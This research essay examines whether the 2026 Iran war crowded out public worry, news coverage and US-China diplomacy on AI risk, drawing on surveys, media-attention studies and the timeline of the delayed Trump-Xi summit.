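Another difficulty is that some people worry about everything. Suppose an anxious woman rates her worry about the climate at 8 out of 10 before the pandemic and 7 during it, when she rates her worry about COVID-19 at 9. Her calm neighbour rates the climate at 3 both times and COVID-19 at 2. During the pandemic, the person more worried about COVID-19 is also more worried about the climate, which looks like affect generalisation. But the woman became less worried about the climate when the pandemic frightened her, while her neighbour, who was not frightened, did not change. To detect this, researchers have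 to follow individuals and check whether worry about the old threat fell most among those who became most afraid of the new one. This is why the Norwegian result is valuable, even though the average fall there was in the direction that the finite pool of worry predicts.

How long people have had a worry may also affect how easily a new threat displaces it. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the decade after the 2008 crash, which would explain why a recession seemed to reduce concern about it and a pandemic did not. They did not test this idea. If it is right, worry about AI may be easier to displace than worry about the climate was in 2020, because most people have been thinking about AI for only a few years.

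A war may also have different effects from a pandemic. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of research on young people's mental health, described the evidence for the finite pool of worry as mixed, but cited work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. However, Rinscheid and Koos (2023) found that neither the pandemic nor the war in Ukraine had undermined Germans' willingness to support climate measures. Supporting a policy is different from worrying, and a policy that reduces dependence on Russian gas may be easier to support while Russia is at war, an advantage that limits on AI companies might not have.

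### Worry about AI during the Iran war

A good test of whether the Iran war made people worry less about AI would survey the same people before the war began on 28 February 2026 and again during it, asking about both threats each time. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports two surveys that come fairly close, although neither asked about the war. The first covered 1,330 American adults in February and March, and the second covered 1,320 in June and July, including 1,241 from the first.

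| Americans' views | Feb.–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Have heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% |

People were about as pessimistic about AI after several months of fighting as they had been around the war's start, and slightly more of them wanted regulation. Opposition to data centres also grew, and this was the only change too large to attribute to chance. How much people recalled hearing about AI hardly changed, though this is a rough measure of attention, since someone can hear about a subject often and seldom think about it.

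The first survey is an imperfect baseline because it began before the war and ended after the war had started. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed half the sample between 17 February and 1 March and the other half between 9 and 20 March. Comparing the two halves would have been a useful test, but the published results combine them. With about 660 people in each half, the comparison would have been reliable only for shifts of around seven percentage points or more.

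Combining the halves of the first sample makes an early effect look smaller. If pessimism about AI had dropped by ten points when the war began and stayed there, half of that sample would already have reflected the drop, and the two surveys would have differed by only five points. Among people who answered both times, pessimism fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. A five-point fall is just inside that range, so a lasting drop of about ten points at the outbreak is unlikely but not quite ruled out.

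### How important AI seemed beside the war

The Annenberg surveys had no questions comparing AI with other issues, so they measure opinions of AI but not its salience. Polls that included such comparisons in 2026 produced very different results, depending on which issues were listed and how many each respondent could choose.

The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled Americans two weeks before the war and again about a week after it began. Both times, people chose their most important issue from the same 15 options, which included neither AI nor the war. The results were almost identical. The share choosing national security went from 7% to 6%, and the share choosing foreign policy went from 1% to 2%.

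Americans did notice the war. In a Napolitan News Service poll that Caldwell (2026) reported on 14 March, 29% of voters named either Iran or foreign policy as the most important political issue. If a list can show no sign of the start of a war, it could also fail to show a large change in the salience of AI.

The news company Puck asked voters to choose from a list of 16 issues that included AI but not the war. In Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 3% of voters chose AI as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, and in its *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% did. The share was therefore low but steady from the second month of the war to the fifth. Both polls came after the war began, so they cannot show whether the share fell when it started.

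An AP-NORC poll conducted on 8 to 12 October let people choose several issues, including the Iran war and AI. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 64% of the 1,119 adults named the war among the most important issues for their vote, and 35% named AI. The economy led with 85%. An earlier article, EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026), put the war at 62% among all adults. If both articles describe the same poll, the 64% figure may apply to a narrower group, such as registered voters.

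| Poll in 2026 | Choices allowed | AI | War or closest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, February | One | Not listed | National security 7%, foreign policy 1% |
| The Economist/YouGov, March | One | Not listed | National security 6%, foreign policy 2% |
| Puck, April | Two | 3% | National security 10% |
| Puck, July | Two | 4% | National security 9% |
| AP-NORC, October | Several | 35% | Iran war 64% |

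The jump from 4% to 35% between July and October overstates how much concern about AI grew. AI did receive more attention that autumn, but much of the difference comes from the number of choices. Answers about the war follow the same pattern. When Ipsos (2026) asked in June for the single most important problem facing the country, only 5% chose war and foreign conflicts.

The war was still prominent in October. It was among voters' top three priorities, along with the economy and healthcare, in the Gallup survey described in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports another AP-NORC poll, in which about 7 in 10 registered voters wanted the next Congress to make ending the war a top focus. So a third of Americans considered AI important to their vote during a war that most of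 them also considered important. This counts against the idea that a war removes AI from people's minds altogether.

The war may have reduced concern about AI, which might have reached 45% without it. We also can't tell from the totals whether the two issues competed for the same people. Since 64% and 35% add up to 99%, it is possible that nobody named both, but it is also possible that everyone who named AI also named the war. If the choices were independent, about 22% of people would have named both. A much lower figure would hint at competition, although it could also arise if the two issues appealed to different kinds of voters.

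Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but it is unclear whether the ranking predates the war. The report uses some polling from January 2026, but the slide with the ranking has no clear date and other slides use polls from March. Even a pre-war ranking would be useful as the missing baseline only if someone later repeated the same list.

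The presentation is more helpful on the gap between worrying about AI and considering it politically important. In a survey of 8,559 people on 22 to 25 January, 69% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, and 57% thought AI was advancing too fast. People can evidently be uneasy about advanced AI without treating it as a leading political issue. The same gap existed seven months into the war. In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September, which EconoTimes also reported, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development, far more than the 35% who named AI as important to their vote two weeks later.

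None of the salience figures separates AI risk from other concerns about AI. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters rated data centre construction as extremely important to their vote, which suggests that local disputes account for a good part of AI's importance to voters. A war could reduce concern about AI risk while these disputes kept the overall salience of AI steady.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms

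Some critics of AI companies argue that warnings of human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Of the participants, 1,500 were British and the rest were American.

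Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on catastrophic risks from AI, one on its present harms and one on its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The third and largest experiment repeated all three ratings.

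The headlines about catastrophe raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If worry about AI were a fixed quantity, ratings of present harms should have fallen in response.

| Effect of catastrophe headlines on ratings of present harms | First measurement | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
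| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Their likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Their impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 (narrowly not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The significance tests in the table correct for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Perceived impact fell in the second experiment, the only sign of distraction, but this did not recur in the third. Five of the six estimates were positive, and the only clearly significant one fits affect generalisation better than a finite pool of worry. In the third experiment, participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

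This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss AI's present harms. It is weaker evidence about attention, because participants could rate everything highly and did not have to choose what to read or talk about next. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the result also does not show whether warnings of catastrophe distort institutions' agendas and funding.

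Competition between AI and a war could turn out differently from competition between two AI risks. Headlines about an AI catastrophe keep readers thinking about AI, and a person who has just read that AI could escape human control may more readily believe that it can also spread misinformation. News about a war usually turns readers' attention away from AI and continues for months. Unlike headlines, the war itself can also affect readers directly.

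The direction of the competition also differs. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether a distant and uncertain danger reduces concern about a familiar one. When a war starts, the new danger is immediate, and the distant one may lose attention. If people deal with urgent threats first, displacement could be much stronger in this direction. But concern about AI's present harms and concern about catastrophe can compete for the same regulators, researchers and grants, while a war draws on many other resources before it affects these.

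Researchers could test the effect of a war more directly by adapting Ekinci and Van Lange's design. They would randomly assign people to read about the Iran war or a neutral subject, then measure how much they worry about AI and how often they choose to read an article about it. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article doesn't report the results. Those results would show whether thinking about AI reduces concern about other problems, but a war could affect concern about AI even if thinking about AI doesn't affect concern about the war.

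## How major events displace other news

Most people cannot observe a distant war or the inside of an AI company, so they learn about both mainly from the news. If editors drop stories about AI risk to make room for war coverage, readers may stop thinking about the risk without deciding that it matters less.

### Limited airtime and the larger space online

The limit on space is clearest on American television, where ABC, CBS and NBC each have half an hour for the evening news. News agencies such as the Associated Press, which supply stories to other outlets, have much more room, and a newspaper can publish as many articles on its website as its staff can write.

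News outlets still have limited staff, and a reporter covering a war cannot investigate an AI company on the same day. Home pages also have only a few prominent places. The extra space has not led outlets to spread their attention evenly either. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They found that foreign coverage of disasters focused heavily on earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and much less on floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

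The time audiences spend on news can expand more easily than a newscast can. According to Screenvoice's *TV Advertising in a Time of War* (2026), American cable news networks reached more viewers and showed fewer advertisements in the first days of the Iran war. Some of the war coverage may therefore have replaced commercials, and some of the extra viewing may have replaced films or sleep, rather than news about other subjects.

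### How to measure a busy news day

To study displacement, researchers need to know how crowded the news was on a given day. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) measures this with "news pressure", the time that evening newscasts give to their first three items. Networks compete for viewers, so they put the biggest stories first and give them more time. When the first three items run long, less time is left for the day's other stories.

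On 5 August 1968, during the Republican convention, the first three items lasted 490 seconds on ABC, 430 on CBS and 600 on NBC. News pressure that day was the median of the three, 490 seconds, or just over eight minutes. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted the former football star O. J. Simpson of murder, the first three items averaged 16 and a half minutes, and NBC covered nothing else.

News pressure depends on a newscast of fixed length. On 11 September 2001 the networks abandoned their usual format and the figure reached 90 minutes, so Eisensee and Strömberg left that day out. News websites have no half-hour limit, so news pressure is a better guide to what television drops than to what newspapers publish online.

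### Disaster relief during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, a similar storm had killed 250 people in India. The networks reported it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

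A difference between two storms could be due to chance, so Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for 19%. Comparing covered and uncovered disasters directly would have been misleading, because the worst disasters tend to attract both coverage and aid, and officials who already plan to help may alert the press.

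The Olympic Games help separate the effect of news coverage on disaster aid from the effect of need. They fill the news on dates fixed years in advance, and there is no reason to expect them to affect how much damage an earthquake does. If victims are less likely to receive aid during the Games, after allowing for the season and the year, differences in need cannot explain it. Economists call such an outside influence an instrumental variable. Eisensee and Strömberg used both the Olympics and average news pressure over the 40 days after each disaster as instrumental variables.

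During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure reduced the chance of coverage by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. These reductions are large because only one disaster in ten gets covered and one in five gets relief. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one at another time. At the highest news pressure in the data, a disaster needed about six times as many deaths as at the lowest to have the same chance.

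Each extra minute of news pressure lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 1.63 percentage points and its chance of relief by 1.19 points. If relief fell only because coverage did, then about 73% of the disasters that lost coverage lost relief as a result (1.19 ÷ 1.63). The main estimates of this share, which also use the Olympics, are around 70%.

That figure applies only to marginally newsworthy disasters, which the networks report on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have brought aid however busy the news was, and many small disasters would never have received any. Across all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. The estimate for marginal disasters is also rough, since one version is 68 points with a standard error of 25, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 20.

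The division also assumes that busy news affects relief only through coverage, but a major event may also distract officials. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg removed the third of disasters with the highest news pressure each year. The estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, although it became much less precise. Baseball's World Series, which requires little work from diplomats, seemed to reduce coverage and relief about as much as the Olympics, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance.

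A war is almost certain to distract officials, so AI policymaking could slow even if newspapers published as many AI stories as before.

News coverage could also sway disaster relief unusually easily, because until 2002 an ambassador could release up to $25,000 simply by declaring a disaster. A law on advanced AI takes many people months or years of work, so one missed evening of coverage is unlikely to determine whether it passes. Lost coverage would matter more for small, quick decisions, such as whether a regulator opens an inquiry into an AI accident or a company fixes a flaw that an outside researcher has reported.

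Slow problems get little coverage even when there is little other news. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that for every person killed by a volcano, nearly 39,000 would have to die in a food shortage for the networks to be equally likely to cover it. AI risk has produced even less to film than a food shortage. But coverage of one event can also help a related story. Networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had just covered one of the same type on another continent.

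### Timing unpopular decisions for busy days

Governments can use major events to release bad news with less scrutiny. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to the British government, wrote a memo telling her superiors it was "a very good day" to release any news they wanted to bury. Her memo leaked, but most officials who think this way leave no written evidence, and a release that looks deliberately timed can be a coincidence.

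Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, analyzed daily records of Israeli and Palestinian attacks from September 2000 to November 2011. They measured news pressure on American television using only stories unrelated to Israel or Palestine. They also corrected for the time that reports on the conflict took from other stories. For example, if a 30-minute newscast spends six minutes on the conflict and 12 on its three biggest other stories, those three stories fill half of the remaining 24 minutes. The corrected news pressure is therefore half of 30 minutes, or 15 minutes.

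Israeli attacks were more likely, and killed more people, when American news was busy the next day. *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017), a summary of the research, compares days before major scheduled American events, such as elections and presidential inaugurations, with other days. Israeli forces carried out attacks on 53.2% of the days before such events and 38.7% of other days. The number of victims per day was about one and a half times as high before the events.

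The details suggest that the timing was deliberate. The pattern held for attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, but not for targeted killings, which the Israeli military considered too urgent to postpone. Attacks also did not coincide with busy news caused by natural disasters, which no one could have planned for. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no such pattern in the timing of Palestinian attacks.

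They also explained why the next day's news mattered more than the same day's. American networks were more likely to report an attack on the day it happened, but the next day's reports more often included funerals and interviews with victims' relatives. An army worried about American opinion would have particular reason to avoid those reports.

Still, the evidence that the timing was deliberate is indirect, since no document in the study shows a commander choosing a date based on the American political calendar. American elections also occupy politicians and diplomats, so Israeli leaders may have expected less pressure from Washington as well as less television coverage.

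Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, applied the same idea to 1,647 executive orders that American presidents signed between 1979 and 2016. An executive order directs the government without a vote in Congress, and the president chooses when to sign it. When the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress, presidents signed more orders on the eve of busy news days. Five extra minutes of news pressure the next day was associated with a 2.3 percentage point increase in the chance of an order, from a base of about 10%. This relationship did not appear when the president's party controlled Congress.

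As with the Israeli attacks, the pattern appeared only with predictable news. Presidents did not sign more orders just before earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings. The pattern was absent for routine orders and strongest for subjects on which the president and Congress had recently disagreed. Next-day reports were again less favourable, because by then journalists had collected reactions from Congress.

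The effect is modest, in that a president would sign executive orders on about 12 of every 100 days before unusually busy news, instead of 10. Television rarely covers executive orders, so most would have drawn little publicity anyway. Presidents can also create the distraction themselves, for instance by giving a speech the next day. Djourelova and Durante could not fully separate this tactic from timing orders around other news, but they found the same pattern for scheduled news that did not mention the president.

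Perhaps nobody outside a few governments knows when a war will start, but once it has started, an official can be fairly sure that it will dominate the next day's news too. Governments and companies therefore have many convenient days on which to release unwelcome news. Deliberate timing is also harder to detect, because one day of a long war offers about as much cover as another.

### No evidence yet for AI decisions

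No study appears to have shown that governments or AI companies time their AI decisions or announcements for busy news days. The nearest research on companies is about whether they publish bad earnings results when investors are paying little attention. Durante and Zhuravskaya cited several such studies.

An AI company could have a similar motive to publish a weaker safety policy, or a report of a serious accident, in the first week of a war. It has the opposite motive when launching a product, because it wants as much attention as possible. Launch dates also depend on when a model is ready and what competitors are doing.

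Announcements would often coincide with major news even without any strategy. If one day in ten has unusually busy news, a company that makes 50 announcements a year will make about five of them on such days by chance. A convincing test of strategic timing would have to show that unwelcome announcements cluster before predictably busy days while product launches do not. There are too few presidential orders on AI to test for strategic timing. Djourelova and Durante needed nearly four decades of orders on every subject to find an effect of 2.3 points.

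### Climate news in the first month of the Iran war

Unlike AI, climate change has a regular count of news stories that covers the start of the Iran war. According to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026), newspapers around the world published 38% less about climate change in March 2026 than in March 2025. The war began on 28 February, but it may not account for the whole decline.

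But most of the decline in coverage since March 2025 came before the war, which began on the last day of February 2026. If coverage in March 2025 was 100, it had already fallen to about 65 by February 2026 and was 62 in March, only 5% lower. The Observatory described March as the continuation of a downward trend.

March has three more days than February, so if the Observatory's figures are plain monthly totals, coverage per day fell by 14% rather than 5%. The table adjusts for the length of the month, again with March 2025 as 100.

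| Climate stories per day | March 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers worldwide | 100 | 72 | 62 |
| Middle East | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| Africa | 100 | 101 | 76 |
| European Union | 100 | 86 | 69 |
| Latin America | 100 | 88 | 74 |
| Asia | 100 | 70 | 62 |
| North America | 100 | 95 | 92 |
| Oceania | 100 | 75 | 77 |
| International news agencies | 100 | 82 | 61 |

The timing of the decline differed greatly between regions. In the Middle East, where Iran was striking neighbouring countries, all of it came after the war began, although the count there covers only six newspapers. In Oceania, all of it came before the war. This pattern roughly fits the idea that the war displaced climate news mainly where people were closest to the fighting, though Africa's steep fall in March fits less well.

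The worldwide figure of 38% also looks too high, since five of the seven regions had smaller declines and only the Middle East had a larger one. A simple average of the regions gives about 27%. If that figure is right, a little under half of the fall in daily coverage would have come after the war began. The decline would still have started before the war, but the war might have contributed more to it than the headline figures suggest.

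In the United States, newspaper coverage rose by 6% from February to March while television coverage fell by 11%. Because March is longer, coverage per day fell by about 4% in newspapers and about 20% on television. Limited airtime could explain the larger fall on television. But daily coverage by international news agencies, which have more room than any newscast, fell by about 26%. Their reporters may have moved to the war, or their customers may have wanted fewer stories about anything else.

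Some stories about the war were also about climate change. Journalists reported that Asian countries were burning more coal because the war had disrupted gas shipments, and that bombed refineries had left a toxic cloud over Tehran. Including these stories in a count of climate coverage can hide how much other climate news the war displaced. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 climate stories in February, none of them about the war, and 95 in March, including 25 about the war. Its total climate coverage has fallen by 5%, but its coverage of other climate topics has fallen by 30%.

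Unusual weather probably also raised the March figures, since Hawaii had severe floods and California had record heat. Part of the fall might have happened without the war, because coverage was already declining. A better estimate would compare the change from February to March 2026 with the same change in several earlier years.

For AI, whose coverage has been growing, a comparison with the previous year could mislead in the opposite direction and hide a real loss.

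### Counts of AI stories around three crises

No one appears to have adequately counted AI stories, let alone AI risk stories, around the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the outbreak of the Gaza war in October 2023 or the start of the Iran war. Several studies come close, but they had other purposes.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) assembled the most promising collection of articles for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. It covers January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the first two crises. They searched a worldwide news database for 40 AI-related keywords and found 178,172 articles from established outlets in six countries. They used the articles to compare countries and political leanings, but did not compare the weeks before and after a crisis. They could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the articles because the rest were behind paywalls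 or no longer online. Older articles have had more time to disappear, so a monthly count of the retrieved texts might show a false increase in coverage.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, searched 18 popular news sites for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning". The sites published an average of 132 articles a month about AI in the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and 842 a month in the six months after. Coverage therefore grew more than sixfold even as the war in Ukraine continued. The study period began three months after the invasion, so the study cannot show whether AI coverage dipped when the war started.

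MarketingProfs reported a company's analysis of online newspapers and magazines in which use of the term "AI" grew steadily from 2016 through most of 2022 and then surged. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in early 2022 evidently did not end the growth, but a description this broad could easily miss a dip of a few weeks.

The GDELT Project's short note *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reports that OpenAI had largely disappeared from television news by April 2024. The war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, may have contributed, but the note gives no cause, and interest in a company often fades when its best-known product is no longer new. Television had also treated AI largely as a business story. The Columbia Journalism Review published figures from early 2023 showing that business channels covered ChatGPT more than general cable news channels did.

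No comparable figures seem to exist for March 2026. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analysed 20,581 AI headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, and these headlines could serve as a baseline if someone extended the series into the war.

AI coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic resembles the climate figures. Future Jobs Canada, a research project at the University of Toronto, counted newspaper articles about AI and data science. Coverage grew rapidly until 2018, slowed in 2019, before the virus arrived, and fell further during the pandemic. It had recovered in Canada by early 2021. The project attributed the later fall to a lack of new innovations and investments to report, rather than to the pandemic displacing them in the news.

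Counts of AI risk stories are even scarcer, and total AI coverage is a poor substitute. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about AI's short-term risks increased sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while those about long-term risks increased only modestly. Most articles had no central argument about risk. A University of Nottingham blog post reported that a search for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" had found over 2,000 articles by June 2023, but it gave only a single total. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* counted newspaper articles containing the word "apocalypse" by year. In 2023, for the first time, more of them mentioned AI than nuclear concerns, even though a nuclear power was fighting a war in Europe. These counts are annual, so they cannot be used to measure changes in the weeks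 after 7 October.

Researchers could avoid much of the trouble caused by the rising trend in AI coverage by copying the disaster study. They would check whether individual AI accidents received less coverage when they happened on busy news days, rather than count all AI stories before and after a war. The publication dates of safety reports from AI companies and government institutes would work better for this than the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The database's entries come largely from the news, so it would tend to omit accidents that a war had pushed out of the news, whereas the safety reports exist whether or not journalists write about them.

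## What crises do to leaders' and legislatures' agendas

An American ambassador could once release disaster relief with a simple declaration, but many decisions about advanced AI need someone more senior. If a trade ministry wants to sell AI chips abroad and a defence ministry wants to keep them at home, neither can overrule the other, so the head of government has to decide. Only a few people can host a summit or commit a state to an agreement. Hiring more officials does not give those people more time for the decisions that only they can make.

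In the autumn of 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over restrictions on AI chips for China. Bessent played this down, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Specialists can draft an agreement while a leader is busy, but the draft has to wait for the leader. American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) recounts that the public commitment came six months later, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Froman, who had attended several such summits, wrote in *Beyond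 Taiwan, a ‘Decent Peace’ at the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that there is "no more valuable asset than a leader's time and engagement".

A crisis takes more of a leader's time when the leader is more directly involved. A president whose forces are fighting must make military decisions every day, while the leader of a country that isn't fighting may lose a few days to phone calls and a foreign trip.

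### The Beijing summit that the Iran war delayed

President Donald Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing from 31 March to 2 April 2026. On 16 March, just over two weeks into the Iran war, he asked to postpone the visit by about a month, and the two governments later settled on 14 and 15 May. *The delayed Trump-Xi summit, Iran, and the US-China relationship* (Hass, Czin and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trump first hinted the trip depended on Chinese help in the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that the war had disrupted, but that his officials then insisted the problem was logistics. Bessent said in an interview, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *U.S.–China Trade Talks in Paris*, that the president wanted to stay in the United States to coordinate the war effort, so on either account the war caused the delay.

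There is little sign that the two governments had prepared anything on AI for the March date. Semafor reported that the leaders would focus on trade, defence and technology, which could have included AI. But when negotiators met in Paris on 15 and 16 March to prepare possible agreements, they discussed farm goods, critical minerals and new boards to manage trade and investment (Lawder, 2026, *US, China discuss farm goods, managed trade in ‘remarkably stable’ Paris talks*). The agenda that Geopolitechs compiled also included tariffs, aircraft and energy, but not AI. Bessent said that the negotiators had not discussed American restrictions on chip exports either. Hass, who has taken part in such preparations, said that the governments had activated only the economic channel.

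Official talks on AI had also stopped long before the war. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that after Trump returned to office in early 2025, the planned second round of the Geneva dialogue never made it onto the agenda. China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but according to the think tank CNAS (2026), they did not discuss it in depth and no further talks followed. Xi might have raised it again in March, since in January and February prominent Chinese policy experts had called for cooperation on AI risks. But without preparation, the most likely result was another general statement.

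The prospects for AI safety talks improved in April, when the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the China specialist Lizzi Lee attributed the momentum for such talks in the days before the summit at least partly to Mythos. Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, then began to worry that their own networks were exposed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cited Mythos as the reason to start a dialogue at the summit.

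Even then, AI was a late addition. On 6 May, eight days before the summit, the governments were still considering whether to put it on the agenda, and China had not named anyone to lead its side, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Standard's *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. The governments were at least considering AI risk in the narrow sense. Fudan University's preview listed three dangers that the *Journal* said they might discuss: advanced models failing or escaping control, autonomous weapons behaving unpredictably, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using freely available models.

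The May agreement on AI had little substance. China's foreign ministry said the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, and Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. Froman observed that this did not seem to cover China's own use of AI in military or cyber operations. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), included aircraft, beef, soybeans, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, but did not mention AI.

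Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by about 10 July. In late July, Quartz (2026) reported that they would take place in September and that the governments had not yet settled the dates, participants or agenda. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend of 19 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the meeting as candid and constructive.

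Xi visited Washington a few days later. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua confirmed the agreement from the Chinese side in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

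Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This principle is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is hard to verify.

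### Whether the delay cost anything

The six-week delay probably did no harm to diplomacy on AI and may have helped it. A summit on 31 March would have come before the release of Mythos, without AI on the negotiators' lists. The presidents might then have waited until September to agree on a dialogue. In that case, the postponement brought the agreement forward by four months, although the first talks might have taken place in September anyway.

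The war did not reduce the number of meetings between Trump and Xi. They had planned as many as four in 2026, according to The Standard's *Trump's Iran war duties, not China disputes, could delay Beijing summit*. They met in May, September and November, and planned a fourth meeting for mid-December in Miami. The best argument that the delay did harm is that an earlier meeting could have started a longer sequence of agreements. According to the same article, the former trade negotiator Wendy Cutler suggested in March that the presidents could spread agreements over the year. A March agreement on AI would have allowed nearly six months of work before Xi's visit to Washington, instead of four.

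The wait between the May summit and the September talks was also about 18 weeks, nearly three times as long as the postponement. The war may explain part of that wait, but the two sides had been slow to organise AI talks before it began. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, described a different obstacle in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). She said China had often sent diplomats without technical expertise to the Biden-era talks and had used the meetings mainly to gather information about the United States.

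The war may have weakened the May summit in ways that are harder to measure. Officials told Bangor Daily News (2026) that Iran was now among the main subjects, alongside Taiwan, AI and nuclear weapons, so the leaders had less time for the rest. Kyle Chan, one of Hass's colleagues, thought that postponement might give American officials more time to prepare, but they do not seem to have used it well. At a forum in late April, a former diplomat still warned of a "malpractice-like" lack of preparation, according to The Star's *Why experts say trade wins aren’t enough for Xi-Trump summit in May* (2026).

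The benefit to AI was therefore mostly luck, because the new date fell just after an alarming model appeared. If Anthropic had released Mythos in early March, the same postponement would have moved the summit away from the time when interest was highest.

### AI measures during earlier crises

Several other AI measures were due within weeks of an acute crisis. Some went ahead as if nothing had happened.

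| Crisis | AI measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020 | EU consultation on AI rules, due to close in May 2020 | Stayed open until 14 June |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | UN talks on autonomous weapons, 7–11 March 2022 | Russia objected to the agenda and delegates resorted to informal discussions |
| Hamas-led attack on Israel, 7 October 2023 | US executive order on AI, in preparation since the summer | Biden signed it on 30 October |
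| The same attack and the Gaza war | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, 1–2 November 2023 | Took place on time |
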